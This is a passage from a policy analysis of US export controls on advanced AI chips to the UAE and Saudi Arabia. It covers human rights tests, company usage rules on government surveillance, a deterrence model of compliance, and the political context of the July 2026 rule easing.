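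The human rights test in the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations is fairly weak for chips. Officials ask whether the recipient could use the item "specifically to violate or abuse human rights". A general-purpose processor has many uses, so an official who wanted to approve a sale could easily decide that the word "specifically" puts it outside the test. Nothing public suggests that the test affected the 2025 licenses for G42 and Humain.

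Still, it required officials to ask when reviewing license applications. Exporters no longer have to apply for a license to supply the Emirati government or G42, so the test doesn't reach those sales. Sales to Saudi buyers still need licenses, and BIS will have to apply the test the next time an exporter applies to sell chips to Humain.

#### Police equipment

The July rule also lets Emirati government agencies receive crime-control goods without a license under Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). The United States controls these goods expressly to promote human rights abroad. They include computers for fingerprint systems, voice identification equipment, polygraphs and water cannon. American rules generally bar license exceptions for such goods outside a small group of allies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts STA from this restriction.

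*License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)*, as published in the eCFR, an unofficial online version of the regulations, still excludes execution equipment, torture devices, shackles, electric-shock weapons and covert listening devices. Private recipients must sign a statement promising to hand over records on request and not to pass the goods to prohibited users, but government recipients in the UAE's new country group do not have to sign.

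Together, these provisions apparently allow the Emirati interior ministry to import an American voice identification system, and Nvidia chips to search the recordings, without a license for either and without promising anything about whose voices it will identify.

The one strong tool BIS has left is the Entity List. It added NSO Group in 2021 because governments had used the company's spyware against journalists and activists. It could list an Emirati agency on the same grounds, even one among the approved buyers. But blacklisting part of a friendly government would cause a diplomatic crisis, and attaching a condition to a license would have been far easier.

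### "Responsible AI" at Microsoft and G42

The security agreement between Microsoft and G42 is the only Gulf arrangement known to include obligations governing how the partner uses AI. Microsoft lists "responsible AI" among the areas where both companies must meet or exceed American standards. This benchmark is odd because the United States has no general law on responsible AI.

Microsoft's joint statement with G42, *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024), gives the fullest explanation. G42 was adopting Microsoft's policies, partly because of commitments to the two governments. The policies cover the design and use of AI applications, safety and cybersecurity plans for training and deploying models, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A joint compliance committee meets every quarter, and staff review progress weekly.

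Most of this is about making AI systems work safely and resist attack. A face recognition system could do both and still help the police find a dissident. The statement says the partnership will promote "democratic norms in cyberspace", but it does not mention human rights, the police or the armed forces.

G42 may have accepted more than the statement describes. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission says staff must notify a central office about "sensitive uses", including those that could significantly affect human rights, and take extra steps before going ahead. If G42 copied that rule, someone there should be reviewing surveillance projects, but that person would work for a company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

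The 2024 statement also contains one rule that outsiders could check, which is that G42 and its affiliates do not do business with anyone on the US government's combined list of restricted parties. That should rule out the RSF's sanctioned leaders and companies, but it does not affect G42's work for the Emirati army.

### What the companies forbid governments to do

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 are more specific. They prohibit developing or using weapons, building face recognition databases without consent, identifying people in public in real time for the police, and using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. Customers need OpenAI's approval for national security or intelligence work. The company has not said whether it has approved any such work for the UAE or Saudi Arabia, although it has signed agreements involving the Abu Dhabi government.

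Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a September 2025 message to employees, Smith wrote that the company had applied this principle in every country for more than two decades.

These rules depend on the company running the service. How much it can see also varies:

| How a ministry gets its AI | Whose rules apply | Who could notice a violation |
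|---|---|---|
| Sends requests to an OpenAI model | OpenAI's | OpenAI, if it keeps and checks the requests |
| Stores and processes data in Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft's | Microsoft sees how much the ministry uses, but doesn't normally read the data |
| Runs a downloaded model on its own chips | At most, the license for that model | Probably nobody outside the government |

OpenAI has caught governments through the requests they send. In October 2025 it reported banning accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that had asked ChatGPT to help design tools for monitoring social media. Checking requests works best against careless users. An intelligence service that expects OpenAI to read its requests can use a different model for that work. The UAE has its own models, including G42's Arabic model Jais.

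### Microsoft and the Israeli military

The best test of company rules against a state customer took place in Israel. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls it had intercepted from Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The newspaper investigated with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. According to Amnesty International, the system held millions of civilian calls, which the unit could replay and analyze.

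Microsoft opened a review nine days later. Reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages. They did not read the unit's files, because the company also promises customers privacy. They found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In late September, seven weeks after the article, Microsoft disabled those services.

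Companies seldom impose a real sanction on an important state customer, as Microsoft did here. But Microsoft did not discover the problem itself. In May 2025 it had announced that an earlier review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith credited the Guardian's sources with information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft could make use of its business records once others had told it what to look for.

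The sanction also came too late to stop the surveillance. The Guardian's intelligence sources said Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article and planned to put them in Amazon's cloud, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not comment. The legal affairs site Lawfare reported that Israeli military officials told local media they had expected the cutoff and backed up the data first. Microsoft continued to supply the defense ministry with other products.

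#### Whether it could happen in the UAE

The system became public because people who knew about it talked to journalists, some of whom worked in Israel. An employee in Abu Dhabi who did the same would risk prison or, as a foreigner, deportation, and no local newspaper could publish the story. Leaks about Emirati surveillance do happen. One of the Americans who worked on the hacking operation described it to Reuters, but only after leaving the country and years after the hacking began.

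Microsoft might also have fewer useful records in the UAE than it had on Unit 8200, a direct customer whose data sat in a European data center that Microsoft ran. G42's subsidiary Core42 sells a layer of "sovereign controls" on top of Azure, which Microsoft promotes as a way to keep data under Emirati rules. If an agency buys through Core42, Microsoft may know the size of the account but little about who uses it.

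Microsoft would also have more to lose in the UAE, where it plans to spend $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029. In Israel, the company cut off one unit and kept the rest of the ministry's business. It could try the same in Abu Dhabi, but it would be unlikely to go further.

The agency could then move its work, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do. It could also run the same analysis in its own building, without another cloud company, because it can buy chips without a license. Before July 2026, BIS could have refused it those chips.

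### Whether to ask for limits at all

One argument for leaving human rights out of chip deals is that a government that resents being asked how it treats dissidents may buy from Huawei, which does not ask. Another is that promises about use are very hard to check. An inspector who counts 350 chips in a ministry's basement cannot tell whether they are translating school textbooks or transcribing phone calls. A promise that nobody can verify may even make things worse by letting the seller claim that it has dealt with the problem. A third argument is that each demand uses up bargaining power that the United States could use to keep Chinese customers out.

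The point about bargaining power is the strongest of these. But the United States could have asked for more when it made the deals, because Huawei had few AI chips to export and scrapping Huawei equipment had probably cost G42 more than a limit on police use would have. The United States has since given up much of what it could have offered in return by granting the Emirati government license-free access with no expiry date.

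The objection about monitoring is right about what the computing is used for, but much less convincing about who uses it. BIS excluded state-owned companies and government contractors from the Emirati government's approval, and it could also have excluded the interior ministry, the intelligence services and the armed forces. Exporters would then have needed a license to supply those agencies, and officials would have had to consider human rights each time. The agencies could still rent computing from G42, so BIS would also need G42 to report its state security customers. Checking those reports would be no harder than checking the screening of Chinese customers, which Washington already asks for.

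A condition about Sudan would be even easier to monitor. BIS could suspend the armed forces' approval if the US government found that the UAE was arming the RSF. Intelligence agencies and researchers with satellite images already look for the weapons, so inspectors would not need to enter a data center.

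## Incentives to comply and to enforce

BIS could suspend the Emirati armed forces' approval with a single regulation. This power would deter the UAE from arming the RSF only if Emirati leaders expected BIS to use it even while the United States wants their help against Iran. Every other condition has the same problem, because a partner that might gain from breaking a term will weigh that gain against the likelihood and size of the penalty.

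### A simple model

A partner keeps a term when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *q* is the chance that Washington then acts, *L* is the partner's loss if it does, and *G* is the gain from breaking the term.

For *L*, take the loss of one large shipment. The 35,000 GB300 chips that the Commerce Department authorized for G42 in November 2025 were worth roughly $1 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025). The other two inputs are only illustrative: a gain of $100 million and a detection chance of 0.5. The condition becomes

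0.5 × *q* × $1 billion > $100 million, so *q* > 0.2

The partner therefore complies if it believes that Washington would punish more than one in five of the violations it detected. That sounds easy to achieve, but the answer changes a lot with the inputs:

| Assumption changed | *q* needed for compliance |
|---|---|
| None | Above 0.2 |
| Loss covers 100,000 chips, about $2.9 billion | Above 0.07 |
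| Gain is $400 million | Above 0.8 |
| Detection chance is 0.1 | Even certain punishment is not enough |
| Loss is only $200 million | Even certain punishment is not enough |

The last row matters because the price of the chips probably overstates the loss from one refused shipment. A buyer that cannot get the chips keeps the $1 billion but loses the profit they would have earned, and it may have an expensive building sitting idle. But BIS could refuse far more than one shipment, and G42 reportedly wanted 100,000 chips a year.

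The commercial gain from cheating is often small. At about $3 an hour per chip, renting 2,000 chips to a barred customer for six months brings in about $26 million. If another customer would have rented them anyway, the company gains only the extra amount the barred customer pays. A company that hopes to keep buying American chips would be foolish to risk its supply for that gain.

Governments also have non-financial reasons to break a promise. The Emirati leadership might want to help an ally in Sudan or do Beijing a favor, and it is hard to put a dollar value on either. The model therefore fits the company G42 better than it fits the state behind it.

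The model also treats *p* and *q* as separate, although they tend to fall together. An administration that does not want to punish the UAE has little reason to look hard for violations.

### What changes the calculation

Only chips that the partner still wants count toward *L*. Because the July rule set no cap on purchases, G42 could try to import several years' supply, which would leave BIS with much less to threaten it with. A worldwide chip shortage makes this difficult, and stockpiled chips become outdated. A company that trains leading models needs the newest generation every year or two, but one that mostly runs finished models can use old chips for longer.

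Better Chinese chips would reduce *L* by giving a punished buyer another supplier. In 2025 the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* suggested that American controls may have encouraged Huawei to develop its Ascend chips and the CloudMatrix system that links them. If so, Washington weakens its future threats a little each time it carries one out. This is another reason to make threats believable, since a threat that secures compliance doesn't have to be carried out.

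European partnerships give the Gulf states only a limited alternative to American chips. MGX recently put more money into a Paris data center built around the French developer Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French quantum computing firm. According to Just Security, these deals reflect an interest in keeping options outside the American and Chinese systems. But Nvidia is a partner in the Paris project, and quantum computers cannot yet replace AI chips. Exporters ordinarily need no license to send chips to France, however, so MGX could still profit from American chips there if BIS cut off supplies to Abu Dhabi.

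Secrecy lowers both the chance that a violation is detected (*p*) and the chance that it is punished (*q*). A journalist who finds Chinese engineers in a data center cannot tell whether their presence breaks an unpublished agreement, and members of Congress cannot demand a penalty for breaking a term they have never seen. Officials sometimes need privacy to threaten a friendly ruler without humiliating him, as BIS did with G42 in 2023. That justifies private negotiations, but it is a poor reason to hide the terms once both sides have accepted them.

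American companies' investments in the Gulf mostly lower *q*. If BIS cut off G42's chips, Microsoft and OpenAI would have reason to lobby for a quick settlement to protect their Emirati projects. The Emirati firm MGX has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*. Emirati assets in the United States could increase *L*, because American courts can reach them, but seizing them would frighten other investors the US government wants to attract.

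### The F-35 talks

The United States had already tried to make the UAE choose between American technology and Huawei, and the UAE walked away.

After the UAE agreed to establish relations with Israel in 2020, the first Trump administration offered it 50 F-35 stealth fighters as part of an arms package worth about $23 billion. The two sides signed an agreement on that administration's last day. The Biden administration kept the offer open but wanted the UAE to remove Huawei from its telephone networks and accept firm limits on its military ties with China. American officials feared that Huawei's 5G equipment could help China collect information about the aircraft. They also suspected that China was secretly building a military facility at a port near Abu Dhabi. Work there stopped after they complained.

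In December 2021 the UAE told the United States that it would suspend the talks. An Emirati official cited technical requirements, restrictions on how the country could use the aircraft, and the balance of costs and benefits. Earlier that month the UAE had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France.

The model helps explain why the UAE refused the American conditions on the F-35. Accepting them would have meant replacing much of the national telephone network and angering China. The UAE could do without the F-35 because the Rafale, though not a stealth aircraft, is a capable fighter. The American demand over AI chips was narrower, since G42 had to remove its own Huawei equipment but e& and the rest of the country could keep theirs. The alternatives were also worse, because no other supplier could match Nvidia, and G42 agreed to the demand.

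The United States gave up a very large sale to the UAE rather than relax its terms for the F-35, so it does sometimes carry out its threats. Yet by July 2026 the UAE had won easier access to advanced chips and many military goods without any announced promise to remove Huawei from its phone networks. An Emirati official could reasonably conclude that waiting for a more accommodating administration is worthwhile.

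### Licenses and investment pledges

The Trump administration also held back chips in 2025, but partly to secure investment. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the November exports only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges, according to Just Security. Officials elsewhere in the government also had security concerns, so the pledges were probably not the only reason for the delay.

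Investment was still part of the deal when the license requirement ended. The UAE had reaffirmed that it would make "matching investments" in American AI data centers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* had recommended in 2025 that Gulf investors match American AI investment in the Gulf by funding data centers in the United States. A reasonable argument for this is that the new data centers would add to the computing capacity under American control.

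Investment and security demands compete for the same bargaining power. If G42 thinks it can end a dispute over Chinese customers by investing more, the penalty for a violation becomes a price it can choose to pay. That price may be low, because a fund that invests $1 billion in an American data center at a normal rate of return gives up very little. Officials could avoid this by settling the investment terms separately and refusing to discuss those terms when they suspect a breach.

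### The Trump family's crypto company

Four days before Trump's second inauguration, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial. Trump, Steve Witkoff and their sons had launched this cryptocurrency company in 2024, before Witkoff became Trump's Middle East envoy. According to a staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, which relies on press investigations, Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. G42's chief executive and general counsel both joined World Liberty's board.

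World Liberty also benefited when MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency for its $2 billion investment in Binance. The issuer of such a currency keeps the interest earned on the dollar reserves behind it. The Democrats cite a Bloomberg calculation that a 4 percent yield on $2 billion would produce $80 million a year, about $30 million of which would go to the Trump family. In July 2026 Senator Warren, citing Trump's financial disclosure, said the sale of the stake had brought him $263 million.

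The Democrats then list ten developments that benefited the UAE, including the May 2025 chip agreement, the November 2025 license, a $1.4 billion arms sale, the end of a government lawsuit against Binance, and Trump's pardon of Binance's founder. They say these decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme.

The order of events is well documented, but nobody has shown that the payments caused any of the decisions. Some items on the list are weak evidence, because dropping the Diffusion Rule removed limits on most of the world and another item is an announcement by G42 itself. Humain received permission to buy exactly as many chips as G42 on the same day, and there has been no report that it invested in World Liberty. The November license therefore has a plausible explanation that does not involve the stake.

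The July rule is harder to judge because it gave the UAE special treatment but not Saudi Arabia. The UAE had bought a stake in World Liberty, but it had also impressed the administration during the Iran war, and outsiders cannot tell how much each influenced the rule.

The White House denies any conflict of interest. CNBC, in an account republished as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, found no evidence in the rule that the crypto dealings had influenced it. That is true but not very reassuring, since officials would not state an improper motive in the Federal Register. Internal messages or sworn testimony from the officials who negotiated the rule would be much better evidence either way.

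The stake could weaken enforcement even if no official did a favor in return for it. Sheikh Tahnoon might believe that the president would hesitate to punish his own family's business partner, and a BIS official who found a violation at G42 might worry that reporting it would end their career. Both would then behave as though *q* were lower. The simplest remedy would be to bar the president's family and senior officials from doing business with companies that need the government's permission to buy American technology.

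### Why the terms eased in July 2026

In late March 2026 the State Department was still linking Emirati access to American chips with "demonstrable security compliance", as Bloomberg Law reported. Fifteen weeks later, BIS ended the license requirement for the Emirati government and G42. It published no audit or other finding that their security had improved in the meantime.

The UAE's relationship with the United States changed because of the war with Iran, which American and Israeli forces began striking in February in what the US government calls Operation Epic Fury. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years and went directly to the White House after the fighting started. They pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming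 a major defense partner of the United States.

BIS cited the war as a reason, writing in the Federal Register that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" in the operation, but it did not describe the help. It also cited the country's work on export controls. Just Security adds that the administration probably wanted to revive investments that had stalled amid bureaucratic disputes and growing Emirati frustration. A desire to reward a wartime partner and revive those investments explains the timing much better than a sudden improvement in G42's security.

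Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that a country that had been a great partner on Iran had not necessarily shown that it could secure a data center.

The comparison with India is also weaker than the UAE Embassy suggests when it writes that India reached the same favored export group by the same path. India had joined three of the four main international export control regimes before the United States upgraded it in 2018, so it had already accepted common rules and regular discussion of its controls with other members. Freifeld reported that the UAE is the only country in the group that belongs to none of these regimes. Its status therefore rests on the judgment of one administration.

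Military cooperation has grown since then. In July 2026 the UAE and US Central Command set up Task Force Talon Synapse, a joint team in Abu Dhabi that works on military uses of AI. If BIS discovered a serious violation now, American commanders who rely on Emirati bases and staff would have good reason to ask for leniency.

The new rule also changed what happens if BIS does nothing. Under licensing, G42 got no new chips until officials approved them, so officials could quietly punish it by not acting on an application. Now the Emirati government keeps receiving chips until BIS publicly removes it from the list. Officials tend to avoid quarrels with allies, so this change alone probably lowers *q* by a good deal.

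G42 is in a different position because its approval expires in April 2027. The deadline is the best opportunity BIS has left, and G42's talks about selling a majority stake to American companies suggest that it takes the date seriously. So far, BIS has publicly asked G42 to change its nationality but not to finish its monitoring system. BIS could still make the extension depend on both.

### H200 sales to China

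In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing H200 sales to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Besides setting conditions on remote users, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows an exporter to send China and Macau at most one chip for every two of the same model shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test samples before the chips leave the country.

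The government has since approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026).

These sales weaken the case for guarding older chips in the Gulf. If a company in Shanghai can lawfully buy an H200, it will pay a smuggler less for one from Abu Dhabi, and diverting that chip does less harm. The sales also make American demands harder to defend politically. Emirati officials may well ask why G42 should turn away a Chinese company that is allowed to buy from Nvidia.

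The case for strict terms on the newest chips still holds. A GB300 has roughly three to four times the computing power of an H200, and the H200 rule does not let companies sell chips that powerful in China. A data center in Abu Dhabi could therefore give a Chinese developer access to chips it cannot buy at home.

The published conditions also make the treatment of G42 look oddly lax. A buyer in Beijing must have customer screening in place to receive an H200, but G42 can receive a much stronger chip without showing BIS that it has any. Screening matters even if BIS trusts the UAE far more than China, because it guards against third parties, such as shell companies, that can deceive a trustworthy host.

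### Whether inclusion has pulled the Gulf away from China

Defenders of the deals argue that the offer of American chips has already led companies to limit their Chinese ties, which exclusion could not do. G42 scrapped Huawei equipment and gave up its Chinese holdings to get the chips. In October 2025, while Humain was waiting for permission to buy American chips, its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy Huawei equipment. "I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The Commerce Department authorized the chips three weeks later.

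Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, welcomed the July rule as a way to keep countries that support American values inside the American technology system. Eastland and King also report in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* that G42 has sought to buy Cerebras's chips, so Feldman has a commercial interest in the policy. His argument is still a good one, because a company with no hope of buying from Nvidia would have had no reason to throw away working Huawei servers.

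The shift is much clearer in AI data centers than elsewhere. In 2025 Lawfare noted that Abu Dhabi's government services platform, TAMM, used the Chinese company Tencent's cloud, and that Huawei's cloud division was helping the Saudi government build a platform for large data sets. In 2024 Aramco's venture capital arm joined a $400 million investment in Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer. Semafor contrasted the UAE's full commitment to American-made chips with Saudi Arabia's warmer relations with Chinese firms.

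G42 and Humain made their concessions while they still needed American approval, and G42 did so under threat of punishment. When BIS lifted the license requirement in July, there was no visible new concession on China. This record supports offering chips in return for specific changes much more strongly than it supports the idea that unrestricted access will keep bringing the Gulf closer to the United States.

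### Saudi Arabia and Israel

Just Security predicted in July that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states would "no doubt" seek the same treatment as the UAE. By early December there had been no public report that either Israel or Saudi Arabia had formally asked for it. They may have done so privately, as the UAE did.

Saudi Arabia has more to gain than Israel from an upgrade when it comes to chips. Humain still needs licenses, while its main regional competitor does not. Israel belongs to another favored group, A:6, and in July BIS was already not enforcing the chip license requirement for that group's members. An upgrade would therefore mainly help Israel obtain other sensitive goods with less paperwork.

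Israel might instead object to its neighbors' access. The Center on Global Energy Policy essay warned in 2025 that large chip sales to the Gulf could violate the US legal requirement to preserve Israel's "qualitative military edge", meaning its ability to defeat threats with better equipment and training. The legal claim looks doubtful because the formal review applies to arms sales, and the Commerce Department treats AI chips as civilian goods. The military concern is more reasonable because the chips can also analyze drone footage or help plan an attack.

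The hope of an upgrade could give Saudi Arabia a strong incentive to comply, because a violation would risk its future status as well as its next shipment. But if Saudi officials conclude that wartime help and investment counted for more than a clean record in the UAE's upgrade, they will put their effort into help and investment.

### What Congress has done since July

On the day BIS announced the rule, Warren and other Senate Democrats called for hearings into whether Emirati investments in World Liberty had influenced decisions on chips and arms. They were in the minority, so they could not summon officials themselves. Four days later, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee at a previously scheduled hearing. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said that day that the arrangement "smells like" an illegal pay-to-play scheme.

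Congress has not reversed the rule, and a law doing so would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Lawmakers have instead worked on broader bills to tighten chip controls, which the White House and the chip industry strongly opposed in July, according to Eastland and King. The chip measures under consideration for the annual defense bill have a better chance of passing. If the Chip Security Act is among them, it could increase *p* for chips in the UAE, but the president's officials would still decide whether to punish any violations they found.

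A new Congress convenes in January 2027, three months before G42's approval is due to expire. Its committees could ask BIS to explain any extension and to publish the conditions. The UAE also has to consider later administrations, because its data centers will run for years. A violation in 2027 might be discovered in 2029, when a different president will decide how to respond.
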